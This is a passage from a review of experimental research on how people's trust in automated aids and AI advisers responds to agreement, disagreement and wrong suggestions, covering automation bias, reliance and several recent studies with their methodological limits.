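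In the first experiment, 301 people each made 30 predictions without learning whether any were right. The first 20 were cases on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly given the same answer. The model agreed with this majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of those cases, depending on the group, but its accuracy was 70% in every group. The researchers kept accuracy constant by making the model disagree with an incorrect majority each time they made it disagree with a correct one.

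The majority was wrong on six of the 20 cases, and the model in the high-agreement group made the same six mistakes and no others. The model in the low-agreement group was right on those six but wrong on six others that the majority got right. An operator who knows they can be wrong might find the low-agreement model more useful, since the high-agreement model could never correct them.

Participants thought the model more accurate, competent and reliable when it agreed with them more often, and reported more trust in it. In the last ten cases, where all groups saw identical predictions, participants who had seen more agreement were also more likely to switch to the model's answer when it differed from their own. The gap between the high-agreement and low-agreement groups was about half a standard deviation. Reliance rose with earlier agreement whether the model was right or wrong, so the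 extra trust did not help people tell good predictions from bad ones.

A second experiment, with 466 new participants, followed the same plan, but after the first 20 cases the researchers told everyone how accurate the model had been overall, either 50% or 80%, without giving feedback on individual cases. Participants relied more on the model when the figure was 80%, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a detectable overall effect on reliance.

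This result helps to reconcile the second view with the first. In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, trust rose after correct suggestions even when they contradicted the operator, but participants could work out whether the aid had been right before they rated it. Agreement seems to matter most as a substitute for such information, though it still has some influence when people have the information. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants gave some weight to agreement even when they received feedback on every trial. Among Lu and Yin's participants who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those it had agreed with more still rated it as more competent and reliable and reported slightly more trust, but if anything they relied on it less.

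### Doubting the aid and doubting oneself

Lu and Yin suggest a reason for this split between trust and reliance. Someone who has often disagreed with a model, and then learns that it was right 80% of the time, may conclude that they are not very good at the task. They would then rely on the model more without trusting it more. The drop in reliance was too small to rule out chance, so this explanation is tentative, but a plain agreement rule leaves out the possibility that disagreement lowers operators' opinion of themselves, either instead of or along with their opinion of the aid.

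Lu and Yin's third experiment, again without feedback, gives some support to this idea. They kept the model's accuracy the same for all four groups and varied how confident people were likely to be when the model agreed with them and when it disagreed. If the agreements came mostly on cases people felt sure about, disagreements lowered their reliance more when they felt sure of their own answer than when they felt unsure. If the agreements came on cases they felt unsure about, their confidence during disagreements made no detectable difference.

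Participants' guesses about accuracy may explain this. Those who had been unsure when they agreed with the model tended to guess lower accuracy for the model, but also for themselves. Reliance on the model varied with the gap between the two guesses. Ratings of the model's reliability were lower after confident disagreements in every comparison. To make the groups comparable, Lu and Yin had to drop 94 of the 402 participants because of how often they had agreed with the model. Dropping people for something they did during the experiment can undo the balance that random assignment creates, so this evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments.

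In *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, Haoqun Yang (2026) measured both kinds of doubt in four experiments with a total of 859 physical education teachers, coaches and senior students. Participants read a scenario, such as an alert about a sports injury, and gave their own judgement. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, that either agreed or conflicted with their judgement. The scenarios had no established right answer, and participants were not told which judgement was right.

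In the first experiment, with 168 people, trust averaged 5.42 after agreement and 4.31 after conflict. The difference of just over one standard deviation (d = 1.061) is large for a single recommendation. These participants knew nothing else about the system, whereas an operator with long experience of an aid would have reason to discount one disagreement.

The second experiment, with 187 people and a different scenario, found a similar loss of trust. Conflict also lowered participants' self-efficacy, here meaning their belief that they could weigh the conflicting information and reach a workable decision with the AI. In the third experiment, with 261 people, self-efficacy fell less among those who scored higher on a questionnaire about coping with stress. This smaller drop isn't necessarily good, because a person who stays confident after a disagreement may be wrong.

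The fourth experiment, with 243 people, tested whether giving a rationale would reduce the loss of trust when the AI disagreed with the participant. Without a rationale, average trust was 5.26 when the AI agreed and 4.45 when it disagreed, a difference of 0.811. With a rationale, the averages were 5.24 and 5.06, and the difference of 0.182 was small enough to be due to chance. The rationale raised trust only when the AI disagreed, perhaps because people look for reasons mainly when they need to explain a disagreement.

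These experiments show that disagreement can lower trust without any sign that the aid was wrong, but they cannot show that the lower trust was a mistake. If the AI was wrong, participants were right to trust it less, and the rationale kept their trust too high. Haoqun Yang makes this point and declines to use the result to recommend rationales.

The scenarios were also hypothetical, so a participant's bad choice could not harm a pupil. In the first experiment, participants rated how far the AI agreed with them before they rated their trust, which may have revealed the study's purpose. None of the four experiments was preregistered, and the surviving records do not show how participants were placed in groups or, for some experiments, how many dropped out. The direction of the effect fits the other evidence, but its exact size is less certain.

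### Disagreeing with the operator and overruling the operator

Some automated systems act on their own instead of making suggestions. People may trust these systems less because they lose control, rather than because they see a disagreement as evidence of error.

In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated smart home that sometimes acted against what its users wanted. People controlled the home through an on-screen phone. In a strong conflict, the home did the exact opposite of a command, for example by switching off a light to save energy just after the user had switched it on. In a weak conflict, it interfered with the user's aim in another way, such as by raising the blinds after the user had turned off the lights for a nap.

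Halvachi and colleagues received 324 responses and analysed 128 after removing careless or inconsistent ones. Average trust was 6.30 in scenarios with no conflict or one weak conflict and 5.70 in those with stronger conflict. They report that conflict did more harm when the home had more freedom to act, but trust did not fall steadily as that freedom increased. Trust was lowest (5.12) in the homes that only offered information or suggestions, some of which sent the user a notice about energy use every 30 seconds. Annoyance may explain that figure better than any judgement about the home's competence.

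A user who turns on a light is expressing a preference, so the home's response cannot be factually right or wrong. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when automation overrides people than about disagreement over facts. Operators who are free to ignore an aid that contradicts them should not feel the same loss of control.

### Brain responses to disagreement

People rate their trust after the event and may not know what changed their minds. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp, can show how quickly a person reacts to a disagreement. Roeder and colleagues, in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, recorded EEG from 34 people as they judged whether 560 pictures of faces were real or computer-generated. Shortly after each answer, a robot icon showed what an AI had supposedly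 decided. A program actually generated these decisions, agreeing with the participant on 75% of trials and disagreeing on the other 25%, chosen at random.

About 0.3 seconds after the AI's answer appeared, the voltage dipped more when the AI disagreed with the participant than when it agreed. Researchers associate this dip, called the N2, with noticing a conflict or something unexpected. Disagreement also produced two rises, at roughly 0.5 and 0.7 seconds, which researchers associate with shifting attention and updating what the person has in mind. The early dip was stronger when participants had called the face fake, and the later rise was stronger when they had called it real.

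People register a disagreement almost at once, even when they have no way of knowing who is right, but this does not show that disagreement lowers their trust. Participants rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100% after each block of 28 trials. Many people's ratings stayed close to their own average, while others' rose or fell over the session. Because every block contained exactly seven disagreements, a change in their number cannot explain these movements, and the experiment could not test whether more disagreement would have lowered the ratings.

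Changes in the ratings correlated with brain activity, most strongly about half a second before the AI's answer appeared, while the participant was still deciding about the face. Roeder and colleagues suggest that people's sense of their own certainty feeds into their trust in the AI, as the agreement-in-confidence heuristic would predict. However, they had expected to find the link in the response to the AI's answer, and they did not ask for confidence ratings during the task, so the suggestion needs a direct test.

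The journal *eLife* published the paper with three reviews, and the reviewers doubted whether the task measured trust. Participants were right only about half the time, so they may have been guessing. The study did not compare the AI with any other source, and one reviewer questioned whether people took a coloured icon for real advice. Roeder and colleagues replied that they had told participants the AI was judging the faces independently, and that interviews afterwards suggested everyone had taken the task seriously. They also pointed to earlier EEG studies that found similar responses to human and machine errors.

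Another objection was that the disagreements carried no information, because the program chose them at random. The AI repeated three quarters of the participants' answers and reversed the rest. The participants were right about half the time, so the AI was too (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5). A participant who judged the AI by how often it agreed with them would have put its reliability at 75%.

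## The view that operators often follow or overlook wrong suggestions

An error or a disagreement can lower trust only if the operator notices it, and on the third view, operators often notice neither. If the label "troops present" leads an analyst to mistake shadows for trucks, the analyst agrees with the aid and may never learn that it was wrong. The wrong suggestion has changed the decision without giving the analyst a reason to trust the aid less. Trust may even rise, because the analyst believes the suggestion was correct.

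### Automation bias in the cockpit

The early evidence came from aviation. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of the pilots followed the advice, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

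Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave automation bias its usual definition in 1998. They defined it as the errors people make when they use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information and weighing it. These include omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong suggestion.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half flew with an automated aid and half with instruments alone. Aviation Today (2000) reported that when the aid failed, the students who had it did much worse than those with only instruments.

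Skitka and colleagues argued that people make these errors to save mental effort, not mainly because they believe computers know better. In their data, that belief was only weakly linked to commission errors. The link had been strong in their earlier work, where participants could easily see all the relevant information.

Parasuraman and Manzey gave trust a larger role in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring automation too poorly to notice its failures. Complacency appears when operators also have manual tasks that compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both automation bias and complacency as conscious or unconscious responses to overtrust. They also noted that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action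 than when it only helps with analysis.

If operators follow wrong suggestions because they trust the aid too much, lowering their trust should make them less likely to do so. If they do so to save effort, they may keep following the aid when they are busy, even if they no longer trust it.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Under either explanation, following a wrong suggestion counts as automation bias only if the operator had access to evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues count only evidence that a person in that role could, with reasonable effort, recognise as contradicting the suggestion. They exclude cases where the workload leaves no time to check.

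They then distinguish two forms of the bias by what the operator does with the evidence. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the aid without consulting the evidence. In strong automation bias, the operator knows about the evidence and follows the aid anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, in which the operator gives the aid's answer more authority than their own simply because it comes from the aid.

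Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

As evidence for the strong form of this view, its proponents cite a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the aid's. The change improved 29 estimates and worsened 38, so about 7% of all estimates showed automation bias. Time pressure did not make these cases more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

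Strong bias is a problem for the view that disagreement lowers trust. An operator who forms a judgement, sees the aid contradict it and then adopts the aid's answer has noticed the disagreement and sided with the aid. They may doubt themselves and trust the aid as much as before.

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss the objection to their category that the pathologists may have been unsure of their estimates and had good experience of the aid, in which case deferring to it was reasonable rather than biased. They reply that whether trust is calibrated depends on what the aid can do, not on how confident the operator feels. They describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The officer has a specific reason to distrust the scoring system in this case, knowing that it learned from data with few such applicants, but accepts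 its "high risk" label because it has generally been accurate.

The example shows that an unsure operator can still be wrong to defer, but it does not show that the pathologists were wrong to do so. The account of their experiment does not suggest that they had a similar reason to doubt the aid. A split of 29 improvements and 38 mistakes could also easily occur by chance, so it is not clear that deferring to the aid made their work worse overall.

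A trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024 provides better evidence that people override their own judgement. Participants studied another player's past choices and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

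### How advice enters a decision

These experiments show what people decide but not how the advice affects their thinking. Strickland and colleagues examined this in *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* (2021). Their 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close to each other, either unaided or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice made participants more accurate, while wrong advice made them slower and less accurate.

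The team explained these results with an evidence-accumulation model. In this model, evidence for "conflict" and "no conflict" builds up separately as a person watches the aircraft, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the answer. Advice could add evidence for the answer it recommends or slow the build-up of evidence for the other answer. The model indicated that participants used advice in the second way, by inhibiting evidence for the answer it contradicted.

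As a hypothetical example, suppose two aircraft are in conflict, and evidence for "conflict" builds up at 10 units per second and for "no conflict" at 6. The operator chooses whichever response reaches a threshold of 20 units first, so without advice they choose "conflict" after 2.0 seconds. If the aid wrongly advises "no conflict" and this slows the evidence for "conflict" to 7 units per second, the operator still chooses correctly, but after 2.9 seconds. If the advice slows it to 5 units per second, "conflict" would take 4.0 seconds to reach the threshold, so the operator chooses "no conflict" after 3.3 seconds, which is both wrong and slower than without the advice.

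Inhibition also partly protects operators against bad advice. The advice adds nothing to the answer it recommends, so that answer can reach the threshold only with evidence from the screen. The operator has to look at the aircraft before deciding, although the advice affects how much weight they give to what they see.

That protection seems to weaken as aids improve. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. Participants treated the 75% aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95% aid, they also accumulated evidence directly from the advice, as if they had observed it themselves. In the example above, wrong advice that added 6 units per second to "no conflict" would bring that answer to the threshold after 1.7 seconds, before the evidence for "conflict" could reach it.

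Participants trusted the 95% reliable aid more, and those who accumulated more evidence directly from the advice tended to report more trust. Strickland and colleagues suggest that this is one way trust affects decisions. The correlation can't establish that, but it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which trust makes people more likely to follow wrong suggestions. If trust does have this effect, the rare errors of a very reliable aid would be the hardest to resist.

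### Documents, faces and hostile ships

Wrong suggestions also affect people in tasks closer to real work. Clinicians have accepted half of an aid's wrong recommendations. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) asked 14 specialists who review sensitive documents to decide whether 24 short excerpts, some with a suggestion and some without, contained classified information. When a machine learning aid wrongly labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and showed the terms behind its decision, the reviewers' accuracy on classified excerpts was 25% lower than with no suggestion.

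A second aid, which applied rules from a classification guide, gave the same wrong label without explanation and had no significant effect. Stites and colleagues conclude that the extra information made reviewers more likely to accept the error. But the two aids also worked in different ways, and 14 people are too few to confirm this.

Their second experiment used full documents of up to 113 pages but had only seven reviewers. After wrong suggestions, accuracy on classified documents was 14% higher than without suggestions, but the confidence interval ran from 85% lower to 113% higher, so the result is compatible with a large harm, a large benefit or no effect. The reviewers were more confident when they accepted a wrong suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. This was confidence in their own decision, not trust in the aid, but a reviewer who feels sure of a wrong answer that the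 aid suggested has little reason to suspect the aid.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* is one of the few papers to compare trust before and after people used an aid that made errors. In its main experiment, 160 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with a simulated face recognition system that was wrong on two of them. The researchers told participants that the system was 95% accurate but gave no feedback during the task.

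Before using the system, 130 participants said they trusted it to help them and 30 said they did not. Its wrong suggestions misled both groups, but had a larger effect on those who trusted the system. On the difficult pairs, where the system was set to fail, the average score of those who trusted it fell from 1.55 out of 2 without help to 1.06 with the wrong suggestion. The average score of those who did not trust it fell from 1.57 to 1.33.

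Average trust rose from 7.46 before the assisted task to 7.78 after it, on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the 30 people who had not trusted the system, 14 later said they trusted that it had helped them. The third view predicts this, but the ratings cover 38 right suggestions as well as two wrong ones, so participants who noticed both errors might still have trusted the system more by the end.

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), the 126 people in the analysis steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship it ranked most likely to be hostile. After each trial, participants got feedback on whether their own answer was correct.

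The aid was right 87% of the time. Participants followed 87% of all its suggestions and 71% of the wrong ones, which means they followed about 89% of the right ones. They could therefore tell right from wrong suggestions to some extent, but not very well. Patton and colleagues argue that participants were not following the aid blindly, because they accepted wrong suggestions less often than its reliability would predict.

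At the end, participants rated their trust at 5.26 out of 7, so they still trusted the aid fairly well after seeing some of its failures.

### Wrong advice from chatbots

People can follow advice that is almost always wrong and become more confident as a result. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, and some participants could see its answers.

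In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with it declined 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have got right without it. One experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

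People were more careful when money was at stake. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In one of these, the payments reduced the average number of times people asked the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%, but people with the same payments and no AI reached 27%. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

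Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust. They suggest that people may have followed the AI because they trusted it, but they also offer two explanations that don't require trust. Having a ready answer may have made committing to one seem to have fewer downsides, or the AI's fluent wording may have removed the feeling of doubt that normally makes people pause.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students what they thought of an AI adviser. The students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the AI. Depending on the group, the AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, which was right in half the cases.

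One experiment gave its 128 students no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of the students for whom it had always been right and 89% of those for whom it had always been wrong. When students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the averages were 4.5 out of 7 for the AI that had been right and 3.9 for the one that had been wrong, a difference that chance could explain. Students had some sense of the AI's errors, since they thought the always-right AI had made incorrect statements less often, but this did not affect whether they followed it.

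In a matching experiment with feedback, 95% of students followed the AI that had always been right and 61% followed the one that had always been wrong. Students rated their likelihood of following the two AIs at 4.1 and 2.5, respectively. This supports the first view, that errors lower trust once people know about them, although most students still followed an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row.

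The experiment without feedback is not evidence against the second view, that disagreement lowers trust. In every group, the AI agreed with the student in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two, so students who judged the AI by whether it agreed with them would have trusted it equally whether it was right or wrong.

The persuasion rates were so high partly because the student had been unsure about the fifth question. A further experiment with 420 students instead used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, an AI with a record of errors persuaded 48% of students in conversation and 16% when it showed only a single line with its answer. Most decision aids are closer to the single line, so the conversation results probably exaggerate how often a plain label would overturn a firm judgement. Even so, an AI with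 a perfect record had no clear advantage without feedback, persuading 38% in conversation and 19% with the single line.

### Whether reported trust predicts reliance

Most of these experiments measured what people did with wrong suggestions. Their decisions would also show what happened to their trust if reliance followed trust closely, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators in a simulator where they had to manage four tasks at once. They could hand any task over to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Before they began, the aviators reported their general tendency to trust automation, and after each of four trials they filled in Jian and colleagues' trust checklist.

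Neither measure of trust predicted how long participants used the automation, how often they turned it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt to turn it on. They accepted more prompts when their workload was higher, and were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management than communications or system monitoring. They used the 70% and 90% automation at similar rates.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a clearer link. Students steered a ship to avoid collisions, using an imperfect aid that advised which way to turn. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the correlation between trust and the share of suggestions followed was 0.45. In the second, with 56, it was 0.59 among students who saw how confident the aid was in each suggestion and 0.67 among those who did not. Squaring these correlations shows that 20%, 35% and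 45% of the variation in following goes with variation in trust.

The results could differ for several reasons. In a simple comparison of 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so Ranes and colleagues could have missed a link as strong as the one in the first ship experiment. Repeated trials made a link easier to detect, but not enough to make their result firm evidence that no link exists. They also studied a different kind of reliance, because aviators who turned on the automation handed over a whole task rather than accepting a single suggestion, as students did when they turned the ship left.

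How Pharmer and colleagues asked about trust may have strengthened their correlations. Students rated their trust at the end, in the same questionnaire where they reported whether they had followed the advice. Someone who remembers following an aid may conclude that they must have trusted it.

Other evidence also suggests a weaker link between trust and dependence. Pharmer and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens of studies that measured both. People who trusted an aid more were not reliably more likely to depend on it, and changes in an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as dependence. The ship study's correlations are therefore unusually high. In the hostile-ship experiment, people given an explanation of the aid's suggestions trusted it more than those who were not (5.49 against 5.03 out of 7), but followed it about as often.

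Workload and other pressures also affect reliance, so an operator who accepts a wrong suggestion may trust the aid completely, or may have doubts but no time to act on them. This weakens the claim that wrong suggestions leave trust intact. Many experiments show that people follow wrong suggestions, but only a few, such as the face-matching study and the work by Jones and colleagues, also show that reported trust stayed intact.

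### When following a fallible aid makes sense

Anyone who relies on an imperfect aid will sometimes follow a wrong suggestion, even if relying on the aid is the best policy. The term automation bias, however, implies that people who do so are using the aid incorrectly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, and they chose questions that the AI would get wrong to rule out sensible use of a reliable tool as an explanation for their results. But participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions, and anyone who had had good experiences with such systems could reasonably have expected a useful answer.

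The hostile-ship experiment shows that looking only at the wrong suggestions people follow can be misleading. Participants identified the hostile ship and its behaviour correctly about 50% of the time alone and 75% with the aid. The aid picked the right ship 87% of the time. By a rough calculation, participants rejected about 11% of its right suggestions and so missed the correct ship in about 9% of all trials. They rejected 29% of its wrong suggestions, which could have led them to the correct ship in at most 4% of all trials. They would have chosen the correct ship more often by following the aid every time, even though they would then have followed all its wrong suggestions instead of 71% of them.

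The same applies to face matching, where participants averaged 91.3% correct with a system that was 95% accurate. But 15 of the 160 got every pair right, which they could not have done by accepting every suggestion. The best performers tended to be good at the task on their own and to trust the system.

Not checking a suggestion can also be sensible, which is how weak automation bias arises. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and always reveals an error, and each missed error adds five minutes of work. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a check saves 15 seconds on average (0.05 × 300), so it is worth making. If the aid is right 98% of the time, a check saves only 6 seconds, which is less than the time it takes. If an error could kill someone, the check would be worth making with either aid.

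Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on a task that they can't verify in a reasonable time. Their criticism applies to operators who have seen enough evidence to recognise that a suggestion is wrong. A better test of over-reliance is whether people follow wrong suggestions less often than right ones. In the first ship-steering experiment, students followed 68% of the wrong suggestions and 72% of the right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance, even though they received a score after every trial. In the second, they followed about 57% of the wrong suggestions and 75% of the right ones.

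## Whether operators notice a wrong suggestion, and which errors cost most trust

The three views make different predictions about how much operators trust a suggestion before feedback shows whether it is right. If operators usually overlook errors, they should trust wrong suggestions about as much as right ones. If they notice the errors, or notice that a suggestion conflicts with their own judgement, they should trust the wrong ones less. Most of the experiments described so far can't test these predictions, because participants rated their trust after feedback or at the end of a run of trials.

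### Trust before feedback

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) collected the ratings before feedback. Its participants were 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians from an online survey panel, who each read 21 vignettes (short descriptions of fictional patients). Every vignette came with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI system. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong.

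Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants learned whether the recommendation was right only after rating it. They gained 10 points for a good decision and lost 10 for a bad one.

Participants rated their trust 0.772 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones (95% confidence interval 0.507 to 1.036), after adjustment for the vignette's position, its perceived difficulty and differences between participants. The gap appeared at the first error, which was the fifth recommendation. Feedback on the first four, all of them right, had given participants no reason to doubt the AI, but average trust in one group fell from 5.38 for the fourth to 3.56 for the fifth.

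Participants nevertheless accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of the 680 right ones (84%). Overall, they made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one. They could therefore tell right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent, and much better than the students in the first ship-steering experiment could.

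These counts treat 50 missing decisions as rejections. All 50 came from a group with a 45-second time limit. Excluding these decisions makes little difference, since participants then accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and 87% of the right ones.

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that people who trust wrong advice less will not necessarily reject it. But the averages could also arise if some participants noticed an error and others did not. Suppose participants who notice an error lower their trust rating by two points and reject the recommendation, while those who miss it respond as they would to a correct one. If they notice 39% of the errors, average trust will be about 0.78 points lower for wrong recommendations, and participants will accept about 51% of them (84% of the 61% they miss). The two-point drop is assumed, but the example shows that the results could occur even if nobody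 accepted advice they distrusted. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether individuals recognised errors before accepting the recommendations.

The lower ratings also fit both the first and second views. A nurse who realises that a diagnosis is wrong also disagrees with it, and participants did not give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

### What fixed cases leave open

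The experiment can't show that the errors themselves caused the lower trust. Choudhury and colleagues divided 42 vignettes into two series and randomly assigned each participant to one. Everyone assigned to a series saw the same patients in the same order, with the same recommendation for each patient. The wrong recommendations therefore also differed from the right ones in which patients they were for and when they appeared.

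If the wrong recommendations happened to be for patients who were harder to diagnose, for instance, participants might have trusted them less anyway. Participants did score their trust 0.474 points lower for recommendations about patients they found harder to diagnose. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't fully solve the problem, because participants rated it after seeing the recommendation, and a strange recommendation can make a simple case look difficult.

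The order of the recommendations matters because participants received feedback on whether they were right. In both series, the second wrong recommendation came straight after the first, so participants had just learned that the AI could be wrong when they rated the second. The main analysis adjusted for a steady drift in trust over the session, but not for the effect of a recent error. An exploratory analysis that adjusted for trust in the previous recommendation found almost the same gap, 0.753 points. However, participants gave that previous rating before they received feedback on the recommendation, so it could not reflect their reaction to the feedback.

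Trust fell by 0.056 points per vignette in one series and stayed level in the other. The series differed in their patients, time limits, and order of right and wrong recommendations after the eighth vignette, so it isn't possible to say which of these caused the difference in trust. A stronger experiment would show everyone the same patient, give half the participants the right recommendation and half the wrong one, and vary the order.

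The acceptance rate may not carry over to clinical work either. GPT-4 drafted the vignettes using a 2010 textbook as a reference, and one physician checked them. Most participants were nurses, who don't ordinarily make all primary care diagnoses themselves and may have found errors harder to spot than a specialist would. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, but more on correct advice than on incorrect advice.

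Expertise may also explain some differences within the group. The gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was wider among participants with more than ten years' experience and narrower on vignettes that seemed difficult. Both results make sense if people have to know something about a case to notice an error. Choudhury and colleagues treat them only as ideas for further research, because they tested many such relationships in a small sample.

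In an older paper, *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images of varying clarity for one second each. An aid then gave a confidence level that the image contained an enemy target. When the aid's stated confidence was 75% but there was no target, the students reported one 63% of the time with clear images and 81% of the time with poor ones.

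The misleading advice raised the students' rate of false reports by about the same amount with clear images (27 percentage points) as with poor ones (24), so poor images do not seem to have made them more dependent on the aid. Even without the aid, they made more false reports with poor images (57%) than with clear ones (36%). They also had good reason to follow the aid's advice, since a target was present in 75% of the images for which it gave that figure.

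In Spain and Bliss's study, some students read that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. This description affected how often they followed the aid, but only when the images were poor, perhaps because they then had less evidence of their own to go on. The study recorded decisions but not trust ratings, so the students may have followed the supposedly advanced aid without trusting it more.

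### A wrong suggestion that confirms a mistake

An aid's error is hardest to notice when the operator has made the same one. In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, such shared errors lowered trust once operators learned the correct answer, even though the aid had agreed with them.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, studied an aid that checks work the operator has already done. They describe a pharmacist who should fill a bottle with medication X but puts in medication Z by mistake. A scanner then tries to identify the pills. If it mistakes them for medication Y, it raises a red flag, because the doctor did not order Y. If it mistakes them for X, it gives a green light, and the pharmacist may send the wrong drug to the patient. Kim and colleagues call the green light an incorrect reassurance.

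They tested this with 35 students and a mental rotation task, in which people recognise an object from a different angle. In each of 60 trials, a student saw a reference object and had 15 seconds to find it among five pictures. The student rated their confidence, then saw which object the aid recognised in the picture they had chosen. They had 10 seconds to press "I was right" or "I was wrong". After feedback, they rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale.

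There were five possible cases. Kim and colleagues report results for the two in which both the student and the aid made a mistake.

| Student's first choice | Object the aid recognises | What this implies about the choice | Average trust change | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The reference object, correctly | It was right (true) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Right | Some other object, incorrectly | It was wrong (false) | Not reported | Not reported |
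| Wrong | The object actually chosen, correctly | It was wrong (true) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wrong | A different wrong object ("simply incorrect") | It was wrong (true) | −0.8 | 62.7% |
| Wrong | The reference object ("incorrect reassurance") | It was right (false) | −7.0 | 24.2% |

Students who received incorrect reassurance rarely recognised their mistake, and they decided sooner, after 3.3 seconds instead of 4.8. So before feedback, many behaved as the third view predicts. After feedback, their trust fell much further than in the simply incorrect case, even though the aid had agreed with them. If disagreement were the cause, trust should have fallen further in the simply incorrect case.

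In the fourth row, the aid misidentified the object but still correctly warned the student that the choice was wrong. In the pharmacy, a scanner that mistakes Z for Y still raises a red flag that stops the wrong drug from going out. The fall may have been only 0.8 points because students judged the aid mainly by whether its warning was useful, and less by how it reached that warning. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger fall after reassurance to outcome bias, because those trials more often ended badly. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

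The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the averages in the table are 6.2 points apart but Kim and colleagues give the difference as 8.98 in their text. Reassurance also appeared on only about one in ten wrong choices, so a student who chose wrongly 20 times would have seen it about twice, and four students never saw it.

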